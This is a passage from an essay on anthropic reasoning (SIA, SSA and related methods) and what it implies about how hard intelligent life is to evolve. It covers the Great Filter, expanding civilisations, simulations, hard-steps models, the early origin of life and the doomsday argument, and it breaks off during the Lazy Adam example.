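Neal's full non-indexical conditioning needs no reference class. The probability that somebody has exactly your memories rises in proportion to the number of people, so the method matches SIA unless the universe is large enough to contain a duplicate of you. Neal points out that nobody living in another galaxy would see distant galaxies from the same angle as in the photographs you have probably seen. A person with your memories could therefore have evolved only in our galaxy, and probably only on Earth. Even so, the method favours a higher *p*, because Earth is subject to the same *p* as every other planet. If intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten, Earth had a one in ten chance of producing it, and if it evolves on one in 10¹², Earth's chance was one in 10¹². The other details of your life are equally improbable either way, so the odds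 are again 10¹¹ to 1.

This is the single-planet likelihood that Whitmire used, but Neal does not have to treat Earth as if it had been chosen before life began. In his version, a theory that made intelligence rare in most galaxies but common in ours would be an exception, because the rarity elsewhere would not count against it.

Brewer and colleagues find it unacceptable that Alice's existence alone makes her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand. This result follows from a short calculation, in which θ is the probability that life arises on a suitable site. Equal credence in every power of ten means a prior density proportional to 1/θ, and the probability that a person with her memories exists is proportional to θ. The two factors cancel, so the posterior is uniform between the prior's lower limit and 1. Of that range, 99.9% lies above one in a thousand,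 and 90% lies above one in ten.

The same cancellation applies to the probability that observers arise once there is life, which is close to what *p* stands for here. Starting out more pessimistic makes almost no difference. With a prior that stretches down to 10⁻¹⁵, you would begin with 20% credence in values of *p* above one in a thousand, and with one that stretches down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, only 0.3%, but you would end at 99.9% in both cases. For someone who accepts SIA, this strongly supports the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.

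### Observers like us

SIA ultimately favours theories that imply more people *in your situation*, rather than more people overall. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply this to theories about life in the universe. Most of the people who ever live may belong to vast civilisations of the distant future, and SIA initially gives extra weight to any theory that implies a great many of them. But you know that you are not one of them, and taking this into account removes the extra weight. The weight SIA adds to a theory then depends on how many people it implies who, like us, belong to a young civilisation, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region that nobody else has occupied. Easier evolution increases that number only up to a point.

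One reason is that we arrived late, when the Earth was already 4.5 billion years old. If intelligence usually evolved within a few hundred million years, more planets would have civilisations, but very few would have one that appeared as late as ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA may therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and does so on many planets with life, but not all.

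A simple model shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose intelligence appears at random, at a constant rate, after an average wait of τ billion years. The chance that it first appears at about 4.5 billion years is proportional to (1/τ)e^(−4.5/τ), which is largest when τ is 4.5. Compared with that maximum, an average wait of one billion years makes our late arrival 7 times less likely, and an average wait of 100 million years makes it about 3 × 10¹⁷ times less likely. Lengthening the wait has a much weaker effect, and even an average of 4.5 trillion years makes our arrival time only about 370 times less likely. But the model only counts against quick evolution, and evolution can be easy even if it is slow. If intelligence needs a long series of steps that each take time but rarely fail, most civilisations will appear late and *p* can still be close to 1.

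### The empty sky

The other reason, which has larger consequences, is that we see no sign of other civilisations, and none settled the Earth before humans could evolve. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the name *Great Filter* for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to turn into a visible, expanding civilisation. The filter may lie in our past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins or intelligence hardly ever evolves. It may also lie in our future, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves or if nobody can travel between the stars.

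Without SIA, a filter in our past explains the empty sky well enough. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021), a post that Mark Xu wrote from interviews with Shulman, makes this point with the estimates of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. Their uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, so life could easily be rare enough to leave the sky empty, which makes the empty sky only weak evidence of dangers ahead. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence against a very large filter in our past, because such a filter would leave few civilisations at our stage, while a filter in our future would not reduce their number.

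In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) worked out the consequences for human extinction. Her post *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead* illustrates them with different versions of a universe that has three planets and three stages of life, where we are at the middle stage. Exactly one planet reaches the final stage in every version, and the versions differ only in where the other two fail.

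| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach the early stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that reach the final stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between our stage and the final one | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose the three versions start out equally likely, and each planet contributes one population at every stage it reaches. SIA first weights the versions by their total populations, 3 to 5 to 7. Taking into account that we live at the middle stage changes the weights to 1 to 1 to 3, so the probability that the filter is ahead of us is 60%. With a billion planets instead of three, the last weight would be a billion, and the filter would almost certainly be ahead of us.

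*SIA won't doom you*, a reply by someone who had at first accepted the argument, objects that the argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is. A large filter is needed to explain an empty sky only if other civilisations have had time to reach us, so the argument's strength depends on when they could have started. Any numerical estimate therefore needs a model of how civilisations appear and spread over cosmic history.

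A filter in our future would help the evolutionary argument, because it could explain the empty sky even if observers like us evolve reliably. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who gives only 0.1% credence to explanations of this kind, such as the impossibility of space travel. Suppose *p* is 0.1 on those explanations, and the other 99.9% of their credence goes to *p* = 10⁻¹², which would probably leave our galaxy with no other civilisation. SIA multiplies the odds for easy evolution by 10¹¹, moving them from about a thousand to one against to about a hundred million to one in favour.

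Shulman and Bostrom also report Grace's argument that the reasoning that suggests intelligence evolves easily lowers the probability of AI powerful enough to cross interstellar space. A sufficiently advanced AI should be good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel, so if civilisations fail to spread, one possible reason is that they never build such an AI. How much the probability falls depends on how plausible the other explanations for their failure to spread are.

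### Models of expanding civilisations

Neal found a formula for the balance between having many civilisations and leaving room for ours. Let *r* be the share of stars that would produce a civilisation like ours if nobody interfered, and let *q* be the share of those civilisations that go on to expand. Let *k* be, roughly, the number of stars from which an expansion could have reached the Earth by now. The expected number of expansions that would have reached us is then *kqr*, and the chance that none did is e^(−*kqr*). In this notation, the weight that SIA or full non-indexical conditioning gives to *r* is proportional to

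*r* × e^(−*kqr*)

For small *r*, the weight rises in proportion to *r*, as in the simple calculation. It peaks when *kqr* is 1 and then falls very fast. In the most favoured universes, we would expect about one other civilisation to have reached us, so it should not surprise us much that none has.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* supplies values for *k*. In its model, self-copying machines, or anything that behaves like them, start from random galaxies, spread at a constant speed and make every region they reach unfit for new observers. If the earliest could have set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now had one star in 10¹⁷ launched them. At nearly the speed of light, one star in 10²⁰ would be enough. These rates give a *k* of about 7 × 10¹⁶ for the slow machines and 7 × 10¹⁹ for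 the fast ones. When the SIA weight is greatest, the machines have filled about 63% of the universe.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, started from equal credence in every order of magnitude for the rate at which expanding civilisations appear. Updating on SIA and on the emptiness of our own surroundings narrows the uncertainty to about three orders of magnitude, however wide it was to begin with. Olson also predicted that if civilisations expand at a speed *v*, as a fraction of the speed of light, the probability that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − *v*³. (The cube comes from comparing the volume from which a civilisation could have reached us with the volume from which its light could have.) At half the speed of light the probability is 87.5% and the expected number visible is seven. At 80% of the speed of light the probability is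 49%. Searches had found none when Olson wrote, but they had covered only nearby galaxies. Olson considers SIA the weakest part of the derivation.

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, a forum post on the same problem, similarly estimates that under SIA, civilisations are about as common as they can be without making the empty sky too improbable. In a comment on the post, Shulman was unsure of its specific figures but accepted the estimate to within a few orders of magnitude.

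Olson and Ord also apply SIA to *q*, which measures how often civilisations expand, and find that it divides the credence in each value of *q* by *q* itself. Someone who thought 0.5 and 0.001 equally likely would now favour 0.001 by 500 to 1, because civilisations can be 500 times as common if they expand 1/500 as often. The same adjustment applies separately to every independent obstacle that all civilisations face, including the risk of extinction. For expansion speed *v*, SIA divides the credence by *v*³, so someone undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% confident in the lower one. Olson and Ord regard this prediction as a test of SIA, since engineers may soon find out how fast a spacecraft can go.

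*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* draws almost the opposite lesson from our failure to detect other civilisations. If nothing suppressed new civilisations, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which is not what we observe. The paper argues that anyone who accepts SIA therefore needs some process that suppresses observers, and that destructive expansion is a simple candidate consistent with known physics. It grants that there are other candidates, but SIA favours some of them over others. The paper assumes that destructive expansion becomes more common in direct proportion to the number of civilisations, which amounts to fixing *q*. When Olson and Ord let *q* vary, SIA favours universes in which civilisations are common and hardly ever expand, because far more people like us live there. If such civilisations are also hard to detect, they explain why we see none and leave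 more observers alive than destructive expansion does.

These models restrict *p* only through *r* = *bp*, where *r* is the frequency of civilisations and *b* is the share of stars that have a planet with life. When nothing limits the number of civilisations, SIA favours higher values of both *b* and *p*. When expansion sets a limit, a universe can reach it with common life and rare intelligence or with rare life and common intelligence, and SIA favours neither combination over the other.

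Suppose that *q* is close to 1 and that you start with equal credence in every power of ten for both *b* and *p*, down to extremely small values. Averaging the SIA weight over *b* gives a weight for *p* proportional to

1 − e^(−*kp*)

This has the same form as the likelihood under SSA, with *k* in place of *N*. It is nearly constant when *p* is above about 1/*k* and falls steeply below that. With slow expansion, SIA then supports *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 10⁻¹² almost equally, although without the evidence of the empty sky it favoured 0.1 by 10¹¹ to 1.

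Neal's numerical example shows the same effect with narrower priors. He considers a single factor in the evolution of intelligence, such as the probability that single-celled life gives rise to multicellular life, with a prior mean of 0.111. If civilisations never interfere with one another, his method raises the mean to 0.137. As he increases the potential for interference in three steps, the mean falls to 0.120, 0.116 and 0.111, which is the prior mean.

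### Simulated observers

All of these counts assume that people in our situation live on planets where they evolved. If a computer simulation of a brain can be conscious, an advanced civilisation might simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, on certain assumptions about technology, such people could far outnumber those who evolved. Someone who rejects SIA can respond that these assumptions may well be false, but that response is much weaker under SIA. If you initially give one chance in a million to the hypothesis that there are a billion simulated people in your situation for every evolved one, SIA multiplies the odds by about a billion, making them about a thousand to one in favour.

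The number of simulated people depends on how much computation civilisations can perform, and therefore on how much of the universe's matter and energy they control. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves often enough for civilisations to claim a large share of those resources. Beyond that point, more frequent evolution of intelligence only divides the same resources among more civilisations. If every star has a living planet and civilisations usually expand, the share they have claimed by now is 1 − e^(−*kp*), the same expression as before. SIA again gives nearly equal weight to all values of *p* well above 1/*k*.

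Simulations also weaken Grace's conclusion. If civilisations always perish or stay at home, none has the resources to simulate people on a large scale, so SIA instead favours universes in which some civilisations survive and spread. The simulation hypothesis undercuts the doomsday argument in this way in Xu's post, though Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which models civilisations that expand and take over territory, likewise found that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

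One possible reply is that Grace's conclusion returns if we ask only what evolved people should expect, because that question excludes simulated people. Another is that a simulated civilisation may not have a great future either. Simulating in detail a civilisation that spreads across the stars would take far more computation than simulating its early history, so the simulators have a reason to stop early. This second reply matters for our prospects but not for *p*, since it leaves the number of simulated people unchanged.

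Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA favours the hypothesis that advanced AI is feasible, whatever the value of *p*, because such AI would make it easier to create very large simulated populations.

### How hard evolution can still be

The table gives the odds against several values of *p*, each compared with the value that SIA favours most under the same assumptions. Where expansion occurs, the figures assume it proceeds at a tenth of the speed of light. The last column also applies if most people like us are simulated.

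| *p* | Civilisations almost never expand | Civilisations usually expand, and every star has a living planet | Civilisations usually expand, and the frequency of life is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 1 | ruled out | 1 to 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹¹ to 1 | ruled out | 1 to 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ to 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁹ to 1 | 500 to 1 | 1,400 to 1 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10²⁹ to 1 | 5 × 10¹² to 1 | 10¹³ to 1 |
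| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁹⁹ to 1 | 5 × 10⁹⁸² to 1 | 10⁹⁸³ to 1 |

No plausible evidence could make *p* = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ credible in any column. Whether 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁷ is credible depends on what civilisations do after they evolve. Someone who accepts SIA, leaves out simulations and has even a small credence that civilisations almost never expand will end up in the first column, because it has the most people like us. If the same person includes simulations, they end up in the last column. With expansion at nearly the speed of light, the threshold there falls by a further factor of a thousand. If simulations can run at any time in the future, it falls by another factor of about 160, an estimate based on how much more of the universe civilisations eventually fill in Olson's model.

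The practical difference is large. Someone who starts with equal credence in every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 as the value of *p* gives a probability of 0.3% to values above one in a thousand. Under the assumptions in the first column, SIA raises that probability to 99.9%. Under those in the last column, SIA raises it to about 18%, or to between 13% and 16% with the lower thresholds. The SSA calculation for a universe of 10²² planets gave about 13%.

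Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence may evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of the resources for creating observers go unclaimed. They also say that the evolutionary argument will seem well supported to anyone who accepts SIA. That is right if the only alternative to easy evolution is one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. But the last column is also compatible with one success in 10¹² planets, and at those odds intelligence would still be hard to evolve.

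## What can the dates and repeated inventions of evolution add?

The observation selection effect guarantees that we live on a planet where intelligence evolved, but not that it took four billion years to evolve or that crows and octopuses are clever too. Under SSA, we can treat such details as ordinary evidence. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the likelihood of a detail is the share of those beings who would observe it. That share may depend on how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

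### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, started from two numbers. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. The first number depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the weakness of gravity, so there is no obvious reason for them to be close, yet they differ by only a factor of two or so. Carter considered three possibilities for the time that intelligence would typically need on a planet like ours if the planet lasted long enough:

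1. It is much shorter than the planet's habitable lifetime. Most civilisations would then appear early, and ours did not.
2. It is about the same. This fits our date, but only through a coincidence between two unrelated processes.
3. It is much longer. Nearly all planets then fail. The few that succeed have to finish before time runs out, and since finishing at all takes great luck, hardly any of them finish very early. Their inhabitants should expect to find themselves well into the planet's habitable lifetime, as we do.

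Carter chose the third and concluded that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

The earlier model, in which intelligence appears at random at a constant rate, shows how much of this comes from the evidence. Suppose the planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years (later estimates give the Earth only about another billion years before the brightening Sun makes it too hot). We appeared after about 4.4 billion years. Suppose also that there are enough planets for someone to exist in every case. The last two columns of the table are scaled so that the highest possible value is 1.

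| Average wait for intelligence | Share of planets that succeed in time | Likelihood of our date under SSA | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 billion years | 0.996 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 5.5 billion years | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 55 billion years | 0.095 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 10¹² billion years | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ |

Under SSA, we compare our date only with the dates of other successful civilisations, while under SIA we also multiply by the share of planets that succeed. Both methods count heavily against a very short wait for intelligence to evolve. But under SSA all long waits fit our date equally well, whereas SIA favours a wait of a few billion years. Carter's pessimism is therefore tenable only for someone who rejects SIA or has some reason to think that its weighting towards more civilisations is weak.

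Even under SSA, the date at which we evolved favours an astronomically long wait for intelligence over one of 5.5 billion years by only 1.4 to 1. Carter's conclusion that the wait is *far* longer than the Earth's lifetime comes from a prior spread over orders of magnitude, many more of which lie above that lifetime than close to it. Someone with a biological reason to expect a wait of a few billion years can keep that expectation.

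### Hard steps

Carter went on to treat evolution as a series of transitions. A hard step is a necessary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom explain the consequences with an example from Robin Hanson. Each person has one hour to pick five locks in sequence by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed. For them, the two easy locks took about their usual times, and the other three took between 0.20 and 0.24 hours each on average, with about 0.24 hours left at the end. If one of the hard locks normally took a million years, its average time in the successful attempts would still be about the same.

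This happens because a hard lock has nearly the same tiny chance of opening in any given minute. The chance that three hard locks open in three particular minutes is the product of three tiny numbers, and it is the same for any three minutes in the right order. Making one lock a thousand times harder divides all these chances by a thousand, which makes no difference once we look only at the successes. For *n* hard steps with average waits β₁ to βₙ, on a planet that stays habitable for a time *T*:

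share of planets that complete every step ≈ *T*ⁿ / (*n*! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ)

share of those successful planets that finish by time *t* ≈ (*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The waits appear in the first formula but not in the second, so the dates on a successful planet contain information about the number of hard steps but almost none about their difficulty. The gaps between steps and the time left after the last one each average *T*/(*n* + 1), a result that *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) credits to Hanson.

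We arrived about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period. Hanson calculated that if intelligence requires seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of Earth-like planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as ours did. With twenty steps the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is about two in ten billion. Four or five steps fit our date best, but only twice as well as one step.

Carter had allowed for only one or two steps, because he thought the Earth had billions of years left. The low number surprised him, since the fossil record had led him to expect dozens. He guessed that many landmarks in our ancestry were unnecessary, and that civilisation could just as well have arisen among animals that lay eggs. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, list the estimates made after climate models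 reduced the time the Earth was thought to have left. Watson preferred four steps, Carter five or six, and Waltham found that as many as twelve were still compatible with the dates.

The limit on the number of hard steps helps the evolutionary argument. Given when we evolved, intelligence almost certainly did not require hundreds of improbable improvements in brain design, which is one way it could have been hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all and the last fell in that period, the chance that any of the other four did too is about 0.5%.

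But *p* can be extremely small even if the number of steps is limited. If each of five steps takes, on average, as long as the planet stays habitable, only about one planet in 270 completes them all, and a single step can be hard enough to bring *p* down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Intelligence can also be rare without any hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear fills every niche and usually cannot develop into a mind like ours. Most planets would then never produce such minds. On the planets that did, evolution would have ordinary dates, so observers there could not tell from the timing that most planets fail.

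### The early start of life

Life seems to have appeared on Earth soon after the oceans did, and many people take this as a sign that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, happens easily. Kipping (2025) calculated how strong a sign it is in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. The minimum odds for a fast origin over a slow one are *T*/2*t*, where *t* is the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life.

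The lock-picking reasoning gives the same formula. If life starts at once and intelligence is a single hard step, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in the habitable period, with a probability density of 1/*T*. If the start of life is also a hard step, every pair of dates with life before intelligence is equally likely, with a density of 2/*T*². The density for life starting within the first *t* years and intelligence appearing when it did is then 2*t*/*T*². Dividing 1/*T* by this gives *T*/(2*t*).

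The odds have risen as the evidence for early life has moved back:

| Evidence | Age (billions of years) | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil mats built by microbes | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in an ancient crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic dating of the last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last figure passes 10 to 1, a common threshold for strong evidence, and Kipping found that it stays above 11 to 1 however much longer the biosphere lasts. But it depends on a recent estimate of when that ancestor lived, which may not hold up. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), the ancestor already had much of the metabolism of modern microbes, had defences against viruses, and lived among other organisms, so either life began even earlier or the estimated date is too old.

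Brewer and colleagues, using full indexical conditioning, showed that earlier papers had disagreed about the formula because they counted different facts as already known. Let λ be the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, *t*ₐ the time it took on Earth and *t*₀ the present. If *N* here counts habitable planets rather than living ones, the full likelihood is the product of three factors:

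- 1 − e^(−*N*λ*T*), for the fact that anyone exists
- (1 − e^(−λ*t*₀)) / (1 − e^(−λ*T*)), for the present date
- λe^(−λ*t*ₐ) / (1 − e^(−λ*t*₀)), for the date at which life began

Brewer's 2008 formula contains only the third factor, and a simplified version of Kipping's 2020 formula combines the second and third. The first factor matters only if life is so rare that the universe might have had no observers.

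With enough planets, the product levels off at low values of λ instead of falling to zero. If life on Earth took 500 million years to start, the best value of λ is only about four times as likely as one start per planet every 10¹² billion years. If it took 200 million years, the ratio is about ten. Kipping's result is compatible with this. Someone who begins with equal credence in a fast and a slow origin ends with about 7% on the slow one. But someone who spreads their credence over many powers of ten begins with most of it on slow origins, and a factor of ten may not be enough to change their mind. Under SIA, the likelihood keeps falling in proportion to λ, which counts against the slow rate in this example by a factor of about a trillion.

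Quick abiogenesis does not show that intelligence evolves easily. It would make planets with life common, but *p* concerns only what happens after life begins. Kipping's minimum odds come from the case in which intelligence evolves extremely slowly, so someone who thinks that life starts quickly but that intelligence is nearly impossible can accept all of those odds.

### Rare intelligence or a slow planet

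Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied the same kind of calculation to the whole sequence of transitions. One version had three: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotic cells (the complex cells of animals and plants), and intelligence. For the average wait before each transition, they gave equal prior probability to every power of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁰ billion years. Under this prior, there was a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of reaching intelligence. Including the dates lowered that probability to 0.2% and gave a probability of about 94% that the chance is below one in 10¹².

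The dates count against short waits, since the transitions took hundreds of millions of years or more, but they do not distinguish a wait of a thousand billion years from one of ten billion billion. The credence given to the longest waits therefore depends on the prior's upper limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary. They would have had to lower that limit to about 40 billion years for even 10% of the final credence to go to worlds where intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of evolving. They think that would be unreasonably strict, because a transition that needs a particular combination of rare changes could take almost any length of time. That is a fair reason to allow for very long waits, though it is not evidence that the transitions need them.

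In their model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ, and red dwarf stars last about a hundred times as long as the Sun. If their planets were as hospitable as ours, almost all observers would, unlike us, live on them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes red dwarfs less habitable by a factor of more than 10,000, which astronomers may be able to check.

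When they repeated the calculation with SIA, the result reversed, and extremely long waits lost almost all their credence. This result assumes that nothing limits the number of civilisations. If expanding civilisations limit that number and the frequency of life is unknown, SIA gives almost no reason to prefer one value of *p* over another above about 10⁻¹⁷. Within that range, the dates are as strong evidence as they are under SSA, so someone who accepts SIA also has to take the case for rare intelligence seriously.

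In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues reject Carter's premise that biology and the planet's lifetime are unrelated. They propose that there were no hard steps and that evolution was delayed until the Earth's environment became suitable. Oxygen did not reliably reach the level humans need, a little over half of today's, until about 400 million years ago, so the planet could not have supported humans for the first 91% of its history. Eukaryotic cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less.

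They also explain why transitions that were not improbable might seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without a trace. Plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium. Biologists long thought this kind of event had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of its kind are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. Or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, by taking the available niches or changing the environment. For example, the first photosynthetic organisms to release oxygen destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.

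Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replied that this leaves a coincidence unexplained: the main transitions are spread roughly evenly through the Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time we have left. For five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the hard-steps model predicts an average gap of 0.92 billion years, close to the 0.84 billion that Mills and colleagues find for the five most popular candidates. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. In any one history they should vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 85% of the mean, whereas the actual figure is between a quarter and a half of the mean. The real gaps are more regular than the model predicts, though with so few of them this could be chance. Hanson and Watson had also proposed even spacing as a test for candidates, which makes it less surprising that the popular candidates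 are evenly spaced.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and the dates alone could not refute it. If the last step became possible only 400 million years ago and would have remained possible for another 1.1 billion, then under SSA the date of our arrival favours an average wait of about 450 million years over an astronomically long one by only 1.4 to 1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found much the same when they modelled the last two transitions as impossible until oxygen was plentiful and animals had reached land. Short waits gained credence, but over 60% still went to chances of success below one in 10¹². If Mills and colleagues are right about the oxygen, our late arrival no longer counts against easy evolution, though that does not make it evidence in favour.

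The steps could also be geological. Mills and colleagues allow that most planets with life may never build up enough oxygen, or may do so too late. That would make *p* small without making intelligence hard to design. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) instead considers bottlenecks at the genetic code and symbolic language, close to the pair that Carter suggested in 1983. A hard step at language would matter a great deal to an engineer trying to design intelligence.

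### Repeated inventions

Intelligent observers will always find that each transition needed for intelligence happened at least once among their ancestors, but they need not find that it also happened in other lineages. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. If the path from that worm to such abilities were extremely improbable, hardly any civilisation would find that other animals had followed it independently. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count these cases as evidence that this part of the path was not very hard, even under SSA. A second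 case is much stronger evidence against extreme difficulty than an early date is, because the probability of a second case falls towards zero as the average wait for the transition grows. This is equally true under SIA.

The evidence covers only the evolution from the worm to the crow. Nervous systems evolved once, before the lineages split, so they could have required any amount of luck. The worm may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made its descendants' brains unusually easy to improve, just as animals with very different eyes all inherited the same light-sensitive proteins. No second species has reached human-level intelligence. The last stage may be hard, but the first species to get there may also prevent others from following, as we may have done with the other hominids. Shulman concludes that three explanations remain open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily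 from such a worm, there is a hard step between clever animals and people, or the worm's nervous system was itself a rare piece of luck. A crow's brain also may not work enough like ours for its evolution to be relevant. A chess program, for example, can beat any human player without being a step towards general intelligence.

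## What are the objections to the self-sampling assumption, and can they be met?

The calculations so far have applied SSA only to evolution. A general rule of reasoning should also give acceptable answers about cosmology, the future of humanity and coin tosses. SSA does well in cosmology, but elsewhere it has consequences that many philosophers find unbelievable.

### Testing theories of a very large universe

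The best argument for SSA is that scientists seem to need it to test theories against observations. The universe may be so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Suppose that, according to a rival theory, it is 3.1 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers would measure 2.7 even then, because they live in an unusually cold spot or are hallucinating. "Somebody measures 2.7" then has a probability close to 1 on both theories, so the measurement isn't evidence for either. The same would be true of any other measurement.

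*The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, solves the problem by considering what share of observers would measure 2.7. If the true temperature is 2.7, nearly everyone who measures it properly gets that result. If it is 3.1, only a tiny minority get 2.7. Under SSA, these shares are the likelihoods, so our measurement strongly favours 2.7.

Bostrom points out that physicists already reason this way when they reject a proposal that Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1895. To explain why our surroundings are so orderly when disorder tends to increase, Boltzmann suggested that the universe as a whole is completely disordered, and that we live in a rare region that became orderly by chance, since life could not exist anywhere else. The standard objection is that small orderly regions would be far more common than large ones, so nearly all observers would live in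 a region just big enough to support them, whereas we see order as far as our telescopes reach. Boltzmann's theory still implies that a few observers see what we see, so the objection works only if we expect to see what most observers see.

This argument supports self-sampling, but not SSA over SIA, because people who accept SIA also use self-sampling. The two rules agree when the theories being compared imply the same number of observers, and the problems with using SSA alone arise only when the numbers differ.

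### The doomsday argument

Let *N*_total be the number of humans who will ever live, and let your birth rank be your place in the order of their births. If the reference class is all humans, SSA makes you equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *N*_total, so the likelihood of your actual rank is 1/*N*_total, as long as *N*_total is at least as large as your rank. If one hypothesis implies a thousand times as many people as another, your rank is a thousand times less likely under it.

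*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) compares two hypotheses about how many people will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose you are optimistic and give the smaller total only 5% credence. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, which is possible on both hypotheses but a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion. The odds were 19 to 1 for the larger total and are now about 53 to 1 for the smaller one, so your credence that humanity will end early rises from 5% to 98%.

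The Bayesian doomsday argument does not assume that being born early is special, because under SSA *any* particular place in a large population is improbable. This makes it incompatible with an endless future, unlike an argument that a teacher makes in *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021). The teacher argues that since we should not expect to be at the centre of history, the number of people yet to be born is probably not close to the 109 billion born so far. Under SSA, if you start with equal credence in every power of ten for *N*_total, there is a 10% chance that it will exceed ten times the number born so far, and a one-in-a-million chance that it will exceed a million times that number.

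The penalty can be large enough to overwhelm almost any evidence. Some predictions for civilisations that spread between galaxies imply populations above 10⁵⁰, and Lacki notes that SSA can lower the odds of such theories by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰. Under SSA, if astronomers announced that they had discovered a vast civilisation, we would have to conclude that they had faked the data, even if we had thought the chance of fraud was one in a billion.

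How the argument applies to humanity depends on what we know about other civilisations. Suppose there are many, and you know that 5% of them end after 200 billion people and the rest after 200 trillion. Each has one person with your birth rank, so 5% of the people with that rank live in short-lived civilisations, and your credence that ours will end early stays at 5%. But if you know only that civilisations are either all short-lived or all long-lived, your birth rank is again a thousand times more likely if they are short-lived.

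Leslie accepts the doomsday argument, and its surprising conclusion does not refute SSA. We have no reliable statistics on how long civilisations last, so it is hard to be sure that SSA gives the wrong answer. Bostrom's next case rules out this defence by using an event whose probability is known.

### Lazy Adam

Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam does not want to go hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer passes their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a chance of one in ten thousand. Suppose their world will have two billion people unless the deer comes. Under SSA, Adam calculates as follows.

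| | A deer comes | No deer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before considering birth rank | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| People who will ever live | 2 | 2 billion |
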